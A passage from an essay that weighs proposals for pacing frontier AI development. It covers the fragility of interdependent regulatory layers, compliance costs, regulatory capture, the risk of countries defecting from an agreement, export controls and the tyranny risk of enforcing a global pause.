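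Adding layers also doesn't make a plan more reliable when each layer needs the others to work. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their system layered and resilient, but they also compare its technical, traceability and regulatory parts to the legs of a tripod, which collapses if one is missing. If each part has an independent 80% chance of working and the plan needs all three, it has a 51% chance of success. If any one part were enough, the chance would be 99%. The tripod comparison probably fits a global pause, and that would make the plan fragile. A chip registry can't stop a training run without legal powers, and a legal limit has little effect if nobody can find the chips.

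### Cost, overlap, capture and defection

Layers can make safe projects slow and expensive. Suppose a developer needs five separate approvals, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly holding up a safe model. If the errors are independent, about 41% of safe models will face at least one wrongful delay. Large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand delays much more easily than small ones.

The usual reply is to limit the heaviest duties to a few frontier companies, as most of these plans do. Governments can also reduce overlap by accepting one report for several purposes, or by recognising one another's private regulators. But sharing reports makes the layers less independent, because a mistake or lie in one report affects every authority that relies on it. A better compromise would be to use one reporting form for routine facts and let each authority collect its own evidence when it has doubts.

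Critics also worry about capture, which happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios reporting summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which followed an earlier essay in September, Karpf opposed giving Amodei so much power and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public.

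Anthropic could benefit if costly rules kept out new rivals. Amodei answers the charge of self-regulation by saying that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. That supports a compulsory law but doesn't settle whether Anthropic should help write it. Exempting small companies would reduce Anthropic's advantage, and independent funding for evaluators would make them harder to influence. Private regulators and certifiers have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies they supervise choose and pay them. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to control this conflict, but audits are a weak safeguard against disasters too rare to measure.

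The hardest objection is that a country that stayed outside an international agreement could attract developers or gain a military advantage while others slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei accepts part of this objection, since he refuses to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing American companies while using export controls to preserve their lead. That could gain some time, but it doesn't require China to slow down.

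Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each conclude, for their own reasons, that nobody could control a superintelligence. If both believe this, neither gains by building one, and inspections only have to reassure each side that the other isn't cheating. If either thinks it could control the technology, it has a strong reason to defect. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses more hope for domestic regulation than for international restraint, but points out that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. It also describes the specialised supply chain for compute as a significant source of leverage.

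That leverage exists while Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But tight export controls could undermine a later hardware-based agreement. American chips could carry built-in limits that both countries had agreed on. If China were cut off from those chips, it would rely on its own, which American inspectors would have less reason to trust.

Some opponents of a global pause fear that institutions strong enough to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Aguirre would leave enforcement to sovereign states and apply it only to fairly large clusters and a handful of companies. This answers much of the objection at first, but it will become less convincing as chips and algorithms improve, because governments would have to lower the caps and inspect ever smaller clusters to get the same effect.
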